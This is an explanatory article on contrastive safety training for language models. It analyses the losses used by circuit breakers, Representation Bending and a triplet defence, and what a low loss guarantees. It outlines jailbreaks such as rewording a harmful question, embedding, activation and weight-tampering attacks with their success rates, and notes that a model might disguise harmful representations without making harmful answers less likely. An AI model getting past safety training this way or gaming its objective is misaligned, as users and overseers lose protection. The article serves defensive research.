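# What Contrastive Safety Objectives Guarantee About Model Behaviour Under Attack

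## What is a contrastive safety objective, and what would count as a guarantee?

A contrastive safety objective is a training loss that changes how a language model represents requests internally, so that harmful and benign requests end up far apart. Such losses come from computer vision, where researchers used them to group pictures of the same object or face. AI safety researchers hope that if a model keeps the two kinds of request well apart internally, attackers will find it harder to extract dangerous answers. But a low training loss only describes the model's internal representations of a particular set of examples, and it takes several further steps to conclude that the model will write a refusal when attacked with an input its developers never saw.

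### From text to representations to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with an input vector, a list of numbers that the model acquired in training. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, write the computation in layer k as

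hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Tₖ(hₖ₋₁)

where h₀ stands for the input vectors and Tₖ for the update that layer k computes. Each layer adds something to what it receives and passes the sum on. The vector hₖ is the model's representation of the text at layer k.

The model converts its vectors back into words only after the final layer. It rescales the vector at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

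Contrastive safety methods usually act on a model's middle layers. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a linear correction for each layer of eight models to see how early the eventual next token could be read off. In the first layers, it was already the leading candidate at about 20% of positions. They found almost nothing when they applied the model's own final readout to the early layers without the correction. So a middle layer can hold information about the answer in a form that the final readout does not use directly, and a change in the distances at that layer has to pass through all the later layers before it affects a word.

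### Refusal and jailbreaks

Learning to predict text does not specifically teach a model to decline dangerous requests, so developers add refusal training. They pair harmful requests with refusals, mix these pairs into ordinary instruction data, and train the model to give the reference answers a high probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the loss as an average over the combined data. Citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, it reports that making refusal pairs about 5% of the data is often enough for the model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

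The other 5% would matter less if users came across those prompts only by chance. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a harmful answer past the model's safety training, and sometimes rewording a question is enough. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3 the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two wordings. The model refused the one that sounded malicious and answered the other in full. Their remedy, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, is to grade the answer instead of the request. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is.

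*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) offers another diagnosis, hypothesising that refusal training often leaves the model's internal representation of a harmful instruction mostly unchanged and diverts the model into a refusal only at the last moment. In its experiment, a standard refusal method barely changed those representations. This probably varies with the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on three models and found that the method, as well as the data, changes how a model computes a refusal. None of the methods kept refusal from depending on a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and allowing small corrective edits.

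If refusal sits on top of representations that hardly change, it is natural to try changing the representations.

### Contrastive losses

A loss that pushes representations apart needs a measure of distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Cosine distance depends only on the vectors' directions. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The two measures can differ widely. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9 apart in Euclidean distance but 0 apart in cosine distance. For vectors of length one, both measures rank pairs in the same order because the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance.

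Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, introduced an early contrastive loss that works on pairs. With d for the Euclidean distance between the two representations and m for a margin, the loss is

- ½ d² if the two examples are similar;
- ½ max(0, m − d)² if they are dissimilar.

The loss pulls similar examples together at any distance, but pushes dissimilar ones apart only within the radius m. If it only pulled examples together, a network could bring the loss to zero by mapping every input to the same point.

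The triplet loss compares distances with one another instead of with a fixed radius. It takes an anchor a, a positive example p from the same class and a negative example n from another class:

max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m)

The loss is zero once the negative is at least m farther from the anchor than the positive is. Suppose the anchor is a harmful request at (1, 0), the positive is another harmful request at (0.8, 0.6), and the negative is a benign request at (0, 1), with Euclidean distance and a margin m of 1. Then d(a,p) is 0.63 and d(a,n) is 1.41, so the loss is 0.63 − 1.41 + 1 = 0.22. The negative is only 0.78 farther away than the positive, which is less than the margin. If training moves the benign request to (−0.6, 0.8), d(a,n) grows to 1.79, the sum falls to −0.16, and the loss is zero. This triplet then has no effect on training unless a later update breaks the margin again.

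Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used a triplet loss with squared distances and a margin of 0.2 to recognise faces. They preferred it to a pair loss because a pair loss draws all pictures of one person towards a single point, while the triplet loss lets the pictures spread out. They did not test the two losses against each other. Most triplets satisfy the margin early and then stop contributing to training, so the researchers searched each batch for hard negatives, the examples that the network most easily confuses with a positive.

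In safety work the classes are "harmful" and "benign". *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) treats two prompts from the same class as a positive pair and a mixed pair, one harmful and one benign, as a negative pair. Its loss rises as mixed pairs become more similar relative to same-class pairs. This loss trains a separate text encoder, which serves as a detector. Other methods, such as circuit breakers and a safety version of the triplet loss, change the representations of the model that writes the answers. For these methods, the link from geometry to behaviour is harder to establish.

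### What the attacker may change

A claim of safety under attack has little content until it comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may see and change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats the two separately. An attacker's knowledge runs from almost none (a black-box attack) to the full system including its weights (a white-box attack), while an attacker's capabilities run from sending queries to altering the model. For methods that work on representations it helps to order attackers by what they can change:

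1. Text. The attacker writes the request, as any user can.
2. Input vectors. The attacker alters the numbers that enter the first layer. This is an embedding attack, and the altered vectors need not correspond to any text.
3. Activations. The attacker alters the representations inside the model while it runs.
4. Weights. The attacker changes the model itself, for instance by training it further.

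The last three generally require a copy of the model, which anyone can download if its developer has released the weights. However, some companies sell fine-tuning of models they host.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports attack success rates for an ordinary refusal-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the first three levels of access. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an answer that a judge model classifies as harmful. It was 12.4% with no attack, 44.5% with an automated search over text, 80.4% with an embedding attack and 91.2% with an attack on activations. More access did not always give a higher rate, since a different text-level attack reached 84.9%. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against attackers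 who may also change the weights. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, with at most a 10% relative loss on a test of general knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how much the higher levels should count. Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack an unrealistically strong threat model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares such attacks to the loads engineers plan for, which are greater than any a building should meet in use. It also reports that the success of embedding and activation attacks correlates with the success of text attacks that the defences had not trained on. A failure at the second level is a breach for a downloadable model, but seems more like a warning sign for a model that a company hosts.

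A proven guarantee that covered all possible input vectors would also cover all texts, because every text corresponds to some list of input vectors. Real guarantees cover much less, typically small changes around one input, and a small enough region around one prompt's vectors may contain no other text.

### Averages, worst cases and test results

Statements about safety come in three kinds that are easily confused. Some hold on average over a distribution, meaning that for requests drawn from a given source, the expected loss or the expected rate of harmful answers is below some number. Such a statement can be true even if the model fails badly on particular inputs. If a model complies with one in a million wordings of a harmful request, its average failure rate over those wordings is 0.0001%, but an attacker who finds the wording that works can use it repeatedly.

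Some guarantees hold for every input in a stated set. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the worst-case question as whether any adversarial example exists in a specified neighbourhood of a natural example. A certificate proves that none exists. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the worst case over all admissible attacks and distinguishes it from stability, which is how little the output distribution shifts under small changes to the input. The paper also distinguishes a model's distribution over answers from the single answer that a decoding rule selects. A guarantee must specify which of these it covers. A model that refuses a request with probability 0.99 will, on average, fail to refuse once in a hundred independent samples.

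The third kind reports what happened in tests. Test results can be good evidence of how much money or effort an attack takes, but they can't establish that no attack exists. Nobody can try every prompt, since there are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. As Che and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour found in testing is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that the model can do. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost over $14,000, but added that this is "not a certificate of safety". The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends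 Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and vulnerabilities in every system that the institute had tested.

### Four steps from a low loss to a refusal

Contrastive safety training minimises an average loss over training samples, in the hope that the model will behave safely even on the worst-case input. Simko and colleagues aim to make a harmful reply unlikely for any token or embedding input. They train on 10,000 benign and 10,000 harmful samples, and acknowledge that this does not guarantee robustness to every attack. An argument that extends results from such a sample to every possible input would need four steps.

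1. From low loss to geometry on the training data. If the loss is close to zero, which distances must hold between the representations of the training examples? This is a question about the formula, and mathematics can answer it.
2. From the training data to new ordinary inputs. Does the same geometry hold for requests that come from the same source but were not in the training set? Statistical theory can address this, usually with a statement about averages.
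3. From ordinary inputs to attacked ones. Does the geometry survive when an attacker chooses the input, or changes the vectors inside the model? The claim now has to hold for everything that the threat model allows, and an average over ordinary requests gives no such assurance.
4. From geometry to refusal. If a harmful request does land far from the benign ones, do the remaining layers turn that position into a refusal? A loss on distances contains no term for the words that come out. The method in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* even moves harmful instructions towards benign ones in pursuit of safe behaviour, so separation is not the only geometry on which researchers have tried to build safety.

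A guarantee about behaviour under attack that starts from a contrastive loss needs all four. A proof about attacks on the training examples would not cover an attacker who starts with a request outside the training set. Even a general proof that attacked inputs keep their distance would apply only to vectors, unless it were also shown how those vectors relate to what the model writes.

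## How do circuit breakers and triplet training change a model?

Circuit breakers, Representation Bending and the triplet defence all start with two identical copies of a model, one of which is frozen while the other is trained. Developers run the same texts through both copies and compare the representations. The loss keeps the trained copy's representations close to the frozen copy's on benign text and pushes them away on harmful text. Only the triplet defence also compares harmful text directly with benign text.

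Each of the three methods adds LoRA adapters, which are small matrices alongside the model's existing weight matrices, and trains only these adapters.

In the formulas below, b and b′ are the representations of a benign text in the frozen and trained copies of the model, and h and h′ are those of a harmful text. Each text is a prompt together with an answer. Simko and colleagues count a text as harmful if its content breaks the developer's rules and the answer is correct and informative, so a dangerous request followed by a refusal is not a harmful example. The losses therefore act largely on the model's representations while it is giving dangerous help.

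### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues, who introduced circuit breakers in 2024, divide their training text into two sets. The circuit breaker set holds harmful answers, and the retain set holds text on which the model should stay as it is, mostly ordinary conversations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses many dangerous requests, which makes its harmful states hard to reach. The researchers therefore removed the harmful requests from the circuit breaker set and kept the answers, so that no request would set off a refusal. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusal behaviour.

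The loss has two terms:

c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ · ‖b′ − b‖

The second term is the Euclidean distance between the old and new representations of a benign text, b and b′. Minimising it keeps b′ close to b, and it is zero only if training has left the representation unchanged.

The first term depends on the angle between the old and new representations of a harmful text. When training starts, the two are identical, so the cosine and the penalty are both 1. The penalty falls to 0.5 at 60 degrees and to 0 at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees the cosine is negative, so the maximum (which papers write as ReLU) keeps the penalty at zero. The penalty therefore stops affecting training once the new representation is orthogonal to the old one. Zou and colleagues added this cut-off deliberately. Without it, the loss would keep falling until h′ pointed in the opposite direction to h.

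A cosine doesn't depend on vector length, so this penalty doesn't control how long h′ becomes. In the trained models, the representations often became much longer once the circuit breaker took effect.

The weights c₁ and c₂ change during training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, c₁ falls from 10 to 5 over 150 steps while c₂ rises from 0 to 5. Training therefore starts by only pushing harmful representations away, and ends by giving equal weight to that and to protecting benign ones. The penalty applies at layers 10 and 20, and only layers 0 to 20 have adapters. The layers above keep their original weights but receive vectors unlike those they were trained on, which may partly explain why a model with circuit breakers tends to produce nonsense when it starts on a harmful answer.

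A total loss of zero means that, at the chosen layers, the representation of every harmful training text is at least 90 degrees from its original direction and the representation of every benign one is unchanged. This doesn't guarantee any distance between the two groups. Suppose a harmful text's representation starts at (1, 0) and a benign text's at (0, 1). If training moves the harmful one to (0, 1), the loss is zero even though the two representations are now identical.

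### Representation Bending

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced the angle with a straight-line distance and added two further terms. With the weights they chose, the loss is

½ ‖b′ − b‖ − 0.5 ‖h′ − h‖ − 0.1 S + 0.3 D

The first term again pulls the model's representations of benign text back toward those of the frozen model. "Benign" here includes dangerous requests followed by safe answers, so the loss also preserves how the frozen model represents refusals.

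The second term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as harmful text moves away from its old position. The researchers apply this term from layer 20 to the last layer, where they found the largest gains, and apply the first term at every layer.

S is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of new representations of dangerous requests, whether a safe or a harmful answer follows. Raising S gathers these representations around one direction. The researchers intend this to be a "refusal-like" direction, so that the model consistently refuses these requests instead of producing random text.

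D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies' next-token probabilities on the benign text. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. Minimizing it keeps the trained copy's output on benign text close to the original's.

The distance ‖b′ − b‖ and the divergence can't go below zero, and S can't exceed 1, so it lowers the loss by at most 0.1. The term that pushes harmful representations away has no lower limit. A harmful representation that has moved 100 units contributes −50 to the loss, and one that has moved 1,000 units contributes −500. The push also doesn't weaken with distance, because the slope of a Euclidean distance is constant. The other terms limit this movement only to the extent that it disturbs the benign representations or scatters the harmful ones.

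As a result, a loss of zero has no particular meaning for Representation Bending. Before the first update both copies are identical, three terms are zero, and the loss is −0.1 S, which is already negative if dangerous requests have similar representations. Training therefore needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the loss. Yousefpour and colleagues stop after a fixed number of steps. They tried 150, 300, 450 and 600, and chose 300 for Mistral 7B and 450 for Llama 3 8B. They report that the method is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the weights of the terms. How far the harmful representations end up from where they began therefore depends partly on when the researchers stopped training.

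### The triplet defence

Simko and colleagues, who presented their method at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, use margins to set where the push stops. Their loss has two triplet terms, a benign hinge and a harmful hinge, where "hinge" means the max(0, …) form. One step of their basic algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of benign and a batch of harmful prompt–answer pairs, N of each.
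2. Run all of them through both copies of the model to obtain b, b′, h and h′ for each pair.
3. Average the N new harmful representations. Call this mean c.
4. Compute the benign hinge, max(0, d(b, b′) − d(b′, c) + 500), and average it over the benign pairs.
5. Compute the harmful hinge, max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + 1500), and average it over the harmful pairs.
6. Compute the divergence D between the two copies' next-token probabilities on the benign pairs.
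7. Update the adapters to reduce 0.5 × the benign hinge + 0.4 × the harmful hinge + 0.9 × D.

The mean c appears in both triplets. In the harmful triplet, the anchor is h′, the positive is c and the negative is h, the text's old representation. This draws the representations of harmful texts together and away from their old positions. In the benign triplet, the anchor is b′, the positive is its old representation b and the negative is c, which keeps benign representations near their old positions and away from the harmful group. Because c is recalculated from each batch, the point that harmful representations gather around can shift throughout training.

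The paper's Equation 8 differs from this algorithm in one subscript. Step 4 uses d(b′, c), but the equation uses the distance from a new *harmful* representation to the negative. With c as the negative, scattering the harmful texts would lower the loss, even though the harmful hinge is meant to gather them. The algorithm and the formulas in the paper's appendix both use the benign representation, so the equation is almost certainly a misprint.

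The researchers trained for 1,100 steps with a batch size of 16. Following Yousefpour and colleagues, they took the harmful representations from layers 20 to 31, the last twelve layers of Llama 3 8B. Their distance d is a "balanced" mix of Euclidean and cosine distance. If that means equal weights, the Euclidean part must supply nearly all of the distance needed to meet the margins of 500 and 1,500, because cosine distance can't exceed 2. A second version adds adversarial hard negative mining, which obtains some of the harmful representations by attacking the model during training.

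The harmful hinge is zero for a text when its new representation is at least 1,500 units farther from its old position than from c, which implies that it has moved at least 1,500 units. The benign hinge is zero when b′ is at least 500 units farther from c than from b. The total loss can't fall below zero, so the researchers could choose the number of steps without worrying that the distances would grow indefinitely.

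The benign hinge allows b′ to drift somewhat from b. Simko and colleagues accept this drift as long as the model's most likely next tokens on benign text stay almost the same, and they include the divergence term to limit changes in those tokens.

### A worked example

This example uses the real margins, but only two dimensions and plain Euclidean distance. A harmful text has the old representation h = (100, 0), and a benign text has b = (600, 700). The batch contains one other harmful text, which matters only because it affects the mean.

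| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New harmful representation h′ | (100, 1200) | (100, 1700) |
| The other harmful text | (500, 1200) | (300, 1700) |
| Mean c | (300, 1200) | (200, 1700) |
| New benign representation b′ | (600, 800) | (600, 800) |
| Harmful hinge | 200 − 1200 + 1500 = 500 | 100 − 1700 + 1500 = −100, so 0 |
| Benign hinge | 100 − 500 + 500 = 100 | 100 − 985 + 500 = −385, so 0 |

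Early in training, the harmful text lies 200 units from the mean and has moved 1,200 units from its old position, which is 500 less than the margin requires. The benign text has moved 100 units and lies 500 from the mean, which is 100 less than the margin requires. The harmful text therefore adds 0.4 × 500 = 200 to the loss and the benign text adds 0.5 × 100 = 50, before averaging over the batch.

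Later, the harmful text has moved 1,700 units and sits closer to the mean, so its hinge is zero. The benign text is still 100 units from its old position, but its hinge is also zero because the harmful group has moved farther away. From then on, only the divergence term holds the benign text in place.

### Four desired properties

Simko and colleagues designed their loss around four properties that they wanted the new representations to have.

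- A benign text should keep a representation similar to its old one, so that the model goes on behaving normally.
- A harmful text should get a representation unlike its old one. The researchers reason that if training preserves the general structure of the space, the old harmful positions will still lead to harmful answers.
- New benign and new harmful representations should differ, so that the model can tell the two kinds of text apart.
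- New harmful representations should resemble one another. The aim is to stop the model from tailoring detailed answers to particular harmful requests, and to encourage uniform replies such as refusals or warnings.

Their comparison of the three losses comes out as follows.

| Property | Circuit breakers | Representation Bending | Triplet defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New benign close to old benign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
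| New harmful far from old harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New benign far from new harmful | No | No | Yes |
| New harmful close to one another | No | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" here means that the loss contains a term that favours the property. It doesn't establish that a trained model has the property, and a model can acquire a property that its loss has no term for. Yousefpour and colleagues compared 1,000 harmful with 1,000 harmless prompts in Llama 3 8B and found that Representation Bending had increased the distance between the two groups, especially in the later layers, although its loss has no term for that distance. The loss pushes the representations of harmful text away from their old positions and holds those of benign text in place, which in this case was enough to separate them.

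### The older losses as special cases

Simko and colleagues also argue that circuit breakers and Representation Bending are simplified versions of their own loss. Their general formula allows a different distance in each of the four slots of the two hinges. One option is a "null distance", which is zero for every pair of vectors and so removes the comparison in that slot.

To obtain circuit breakers, they remove both comparisons with the mean. The benign hinge then contains only the distance between b and b′, which is never negative, so with a margin of 0 the maximum changes nothing and the retain term remains. (They write this term with a squared distance, where Zou and colleagues have a plain one.) In the harmful hinge they use the cosine distance and a margin of 1:

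max(0, 0 − (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 1) = max(0, cos(h, h′))

This is exactly the circuit-breaker penalty, which stops at a right angle, a margin of 1 in cosine distance. Circuit breakers therefore resemble the early pair loss of Hadsell and colleagues, with the old and new representations of a benign text as the similar pair and those of a harmful text as the dissimilar pair.

Representation Bending is harder to match to the triplet loss, because its term S compares every harmful text with every other one, while the triplet loss compares each text with the mean. Suppose n representations of length one have a mean of length r. Their average cosine similarity over all pairs is (n r² − 1)/(n − 1), and their average cosine distance from the mean is 1 − r. As r grows, the similarity rises and the distance falls, so pulling all pairs together is the same goal as pulling every text towards the mean. But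 the two expressions have different slopes, so replacing one with the other changes the weight of this goal relative to the rest of the loss. The match is therefore looser than the one for circuit breakers.

With that replacement, and leaving out the weights, the harmful part of Representation Bending becomes

max(0, d(h′, c) − ‖h′ − h‖ + m)

where d is the cosine distance and the margin m is so large that the expression inside never reaches zero. The maximum then has no effect, and the margin is a constant that doesn't influence training. Simko and colleagues list this margin as infinite. On this reading, Representation Bending is a triplet loss that no finite movement can satisfy, and a finite margin is what makes it stop. The derivation leaves out the divergence term, which both methods have anyway.

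### No term for the answer

All three losses push the model's representations of harmful text away from their original positions, and two also pull those representations closer together. None has a term that specifies what the model should write in reply to a harmful prompt. Two of the methods include a divergence term that does constrain the model's output, but only on benign training text.

Circuit breakers train a harmful representation to be orthogonal to its original value, but don't specify which direction it should take. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vast number of directions meet that condition. Zou and colleagues mention two possible targets, a refusal direction and the representation of the token that ends a reply, but leave both to future work. They did test a fixed random vector as the target, and training failed to converge.

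The other two methods gather harmful texts around a common direction or point. Their designers hope this will make the model refuse, but the formulas don't require it to. In the triplet defence, c is the mean of the current batch of harmful texts, and the loss would be just as low if the region around c led to gibberish. Simko and colleagues want a model that "breaks" when it receives a harmful prompt, which could mean either refusal or gibberish.

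Refusals enter training mainly through the data. Zou and colleagues and Yousefpour and colleagues both include refusals among the texts whose representations should stay the same, which gives a model that can already refuse some protection against losing that ability. Representation Bending goes a little further, because S also pulls the representations of harmful answers towards those of safe ones. Even so, when Yousefpour and colleagues forced their model to begin a harmful reply, it continued with random, low-confidence tokens. By contrast, Simko and colleagues name only UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, as their source of benign data.

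Moving a harmful representation also does not necessarily make a harmful answer unlikely. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) combined circuit breakers with a preference loss that favours useless answers over dangerous ones. They warn that a model trained this way may learn to shift or disguise its harmful representations without making the harmful answers much less probable. To prevent this, they added a penalty on the words themselves, based on the ordinary language-modelling loss on a harmful answer, which rises as the answer becomes less probable. The penalty grows with the square of the amount by which this loss falls below a set threshold. It is zero once the answer is improbable enough, whatever the model would write instead.

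## What arrangement of representations does a low loss force?

The first of the four steps is to infer from a low training loss how the representations of the training data are arranged. Several theorems show that contrastive losses built on a softmax are lowest when each class shrinks to a single point and these points are as far apart as possible. Triplet losses constrain the arrangement much less, since many quite different arrangements bring them to zero. The theorems also rely on assumptions that safety training doesn't meet.

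### Alignment and uniformity

The softmax losses use representations of length one, so the inner product of two representations equals the cosine of the angle between them. For an anchor a, a positive p and M negatives n₁, …, n_M, the loss is

−log [ exp(a·p/τ) / (exp(a·p/τ) + exp(a·n₁/τ) + … + exp(a·n_M/τ)) ]

The temperature τ is a positive constant, and lowering it magnifies differences between cosines. The loss falls as the positive moves closer to the anchor and the negatives move away, but unlike a hinge loss, it never reaches zero.

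Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, studied this loss without class labels. The positive is then another version of the anchor, such as a differently cropped copy of the same picture, and the negatives are random examples. They proved that as M grows, the average loss minus log M approaches the sum of two terms, where E stands for an average over the data:

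−E[a·p]/τ + E[ log E[exp(a·n/τ)] ]

The first term measures alignment and is lowest when both versions of every example have the same representation. The second measures uniformity and is lowest when the representations spread evenly over the sphere. The proof first splits the logarithm of the fraction into these two parts. As M grows, the average over M sampled negatives approaches the average over all the data by the law of large numbers, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

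A finite dataset can't cover a sphere evenly, so no encoder satisfies both conditions perfectly on real training data. The larger problem for safety is that neither term in the loss depends on whether a request is harmful. If the overall spread is even, uniformity is the same whether the harmful requests all lie in one half of the sphere or are mixed with benign ones. The loss needs labels to separate the two kinds of request reliably.

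### Class collapse and the simplex arrangement

When labels are available, every other member of the anchor's class can serve as a positive, and the loss averages over them. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out which arrangements minimise this supervised contrastive loss. Their theorem assumes that

- all K classes have the same number of examples;
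- all representations have the same length, in a space with at least K − 1 dimensions;
- the loss adds up every possible batch of a fixed size;
- the encoder can place the training examples anywhere on the sphere.

Under these conditions, the loss is at its minimum exactly when all examples of a class share one representation (class collapse) and the class centres form a regular simplex, which means that the centres add up to zero and every pair is separated by the same angle. Three centres sit 120 degrees apart, and four form a tetrahedron. Two centres that add up to zero must be opposite points, so the loss for harmful and benign requests is at its minimum when each class collapses to a point opposite the other.

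For two classes, a short argument is enough. Take an anchor in a batch with P other members of its own class and N members of the other class. Let s be its average cosine with its own class and t its average cosine with the other, and set the temperature to 1. Because the exponential function is convex, replacing the individual cosines with their averages can only lower the loss (this is Jensen's inequality). The loss is therefore at least

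log(P + N · exp(t − s))

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so t − s can't fall below −2. It equals −2 only if the anchor's whole class is at the anchor's position and the whole other class is at the opposite point. Both conditions can hold for every anchor at once, so this is the only arrangement that minimises t − s for every anchor.

Three or more centres can't all be opposite one another. If K centres have length one and the average cosine between different centres is c, their sum has a squared length of K + K(K − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1), which is the cosine in a regular simplex. The full proof is harder because the best arrangement for one batch depends on which classes it contains. Graf and colleagues group the batch terms by how many examples of a class they include, then apply Jensen's inequality to each group. This separates attraction from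 repulsion, and assuming equal class sizes lets them add up the terms.

They also proved that ordinary classifier training with the cross-entropy loss has the same ideal geometry when the lengths of the representations are capped. Class collapse is therefore not unique to contrastive methods.

### A low loss is not a minimal loss

The theorem describes exact minimisers, but real training stops before reaching one. How much this matters depends heavily on the temperature. The table gives the loss per anchor for a single batch of two harmful and two benign texts.

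| Arrangement | Loss at temperature 1 | Loss at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes collapsed, at opposite points | 0.24 | 0.000000004 |
| Class centres in opposite directions, members of a class 60 degrees apart | 0.46 | 0.00005 |
| Both classes collapsed, at right angles | 0.55 | 0.00009 |

At a temperature of 0.1, which Graf and colleagues used in their experiments, all three losses are practically zero. A developer who saw a loss of 0.0001 couldn't conclude that the classes had collapsed or were opposite each other.

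Graf and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. After 100,000 steps its loss was 824.731 per batch of 256 images, against a theoretical minimum of 824.487, a difference of about 0.001 per image. Yet the class centres were noticeably closer together than in a simplex. The network's last layer outputs only non-negative numbers, so its representations can't be more than 90 degrees apart. With ten classes the ideal angle is 96 degrees, so this limit reduces it only slightly, but with two classes it would halve the angle. Hidden vectors in language models can usually have negative entries, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

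Training could also get stuck in a local minimum where the arrangement is poor. Behnia and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, proved that every local minimum of this loss is global, and unique except for rotations, if the representations can move freely, the space has more dimensions than there are classes, and the temperature is high enough. For a large balanced dataset with k classes, the temperature must exceed about 2/log k. For two classes that threshold is 2.9, far above the usual values, and a temperature of 0.1 would require about 485 million classes. They nevertheless call the condition "not restrictive in practical settings", and conjecture that it can be relaxed.

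### Unequal classes and missing labels

Safety datasets often contain far more benign text than harmful text. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to classes of unequal size and to a broad family of losses. Class collapse remains optimal, but the class centres generally no longer form a regular simplex. The angles between them depend on the class proportions, and convex optimisation can compute them.

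With two classes, the ideal is still two opposite points, whatever the class proportions. The researchers proved that the optimal centres of C classes span at most C − 1 dimensions, so two centres must lie on one line, and the loss is lower when they point in opposite directions.

If developers divide harmful text into several classes, such as weapons, fraud and hacking, the optimal arrangement depends on the proportions of the classes. Suppose benign text makes up more than about 93% of the data and the harmful classes are equally large. At the optimum of a standard softmax loss, all harmful classes then sit at one point opposite the benign class. The 93% threshold is sufficient for this merger, but the classes may also merge at a lower share.

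Another extension concerns training without labels. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared a label-free loss with a supervised one that draws negatives only from other classes. The two formulas differ only in the same-class examples that the first also treats as negatives. No exponential of a cosine is more than e² times another, so these extra terms have a limited effect. For C balanced classes, the two losses differ by at most

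log(1 + e²/(C − 1))

The bound on the gap between the supervised and label-free losses is 0.07 for 100 classes but 2.13 for two. The supervised loss can vary by at most 4 between its best and worst arrangements, so the bound is too weak to be of much use when the two classes are harmful and benign requests. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that similar losses also don't guarantee similar representations. When they classified CIFAR-10 test images by the nearest class centre, using 100 labelled images per class, accuracy was 95.7% with the supervised loss and 85.3% with the label-free one.

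### Zero triplet loss without collapse

The pair loss of Hadsell and colleagues also forces collapse at zero loss, because it penalises any distance between similar examples. The triplet loss doesn't, because it only sets a minimum difference between two distances.

Suppose four harmful texts have representations (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), four benign texts have (10, 0), (10, 1), (10, 2) and (10, 3), and the margin is 1. Texts of the same class are at most 3 apart, and every harmful text is at least 10 from every benign one. The worst triplet gives 3 − 10 + 1 = −6, so the loss is zero for every triplet. It stays at zero if the harmful texts swap places, form two clusters within the same range or collapse to a point there.

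More generally, the loss is zero whenever the smallest distance between classes exceeds the largest distance within a class by at least the margin. Levi, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses*, also point out that the triplet loss has many such solutions, though the condition they state is too loose to guarantee zero loss.

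The classes also don't have to lie in opposite directions. Adding the same vector to every representation leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged. If the representations of the eight texts above all move 1,000 units to the right, they point in almost the same direction and the loss is still zero.

Zero loss on every triplet guarantees that a flat boundary separates the harmful representations from the benign ones in the training data. If no such boundary existed, some weighted average of the harmful representations would equal some weighted average of the benign ones. With those weights, the average squared distance between the groups would equal the sum of the groups' variances around that shared average. But a group's variance is half the average squared distance between its members, and zero loss places each anchor closer to every member of its own group than to any member of the other.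 Each variance would therefore be less than half the average squared distance between the groups, so the two could not add up to it.

Nguyen and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by a different route. Their results hold for a triplet loss on representations of at most unit length, except for the results that require a unique minimum. Two opposite points therefore minimise that loss, but other arrangements can too.

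### How label noise changes the optimum

Whether a request is harmful is often debatable, so some training labels will be wrong. Levi and colleagues studied the case where each example independently receives its correct label with probability p > 1/2. They proved that an arrangement that minimises the expected triplet loss collapses each class to a single point.

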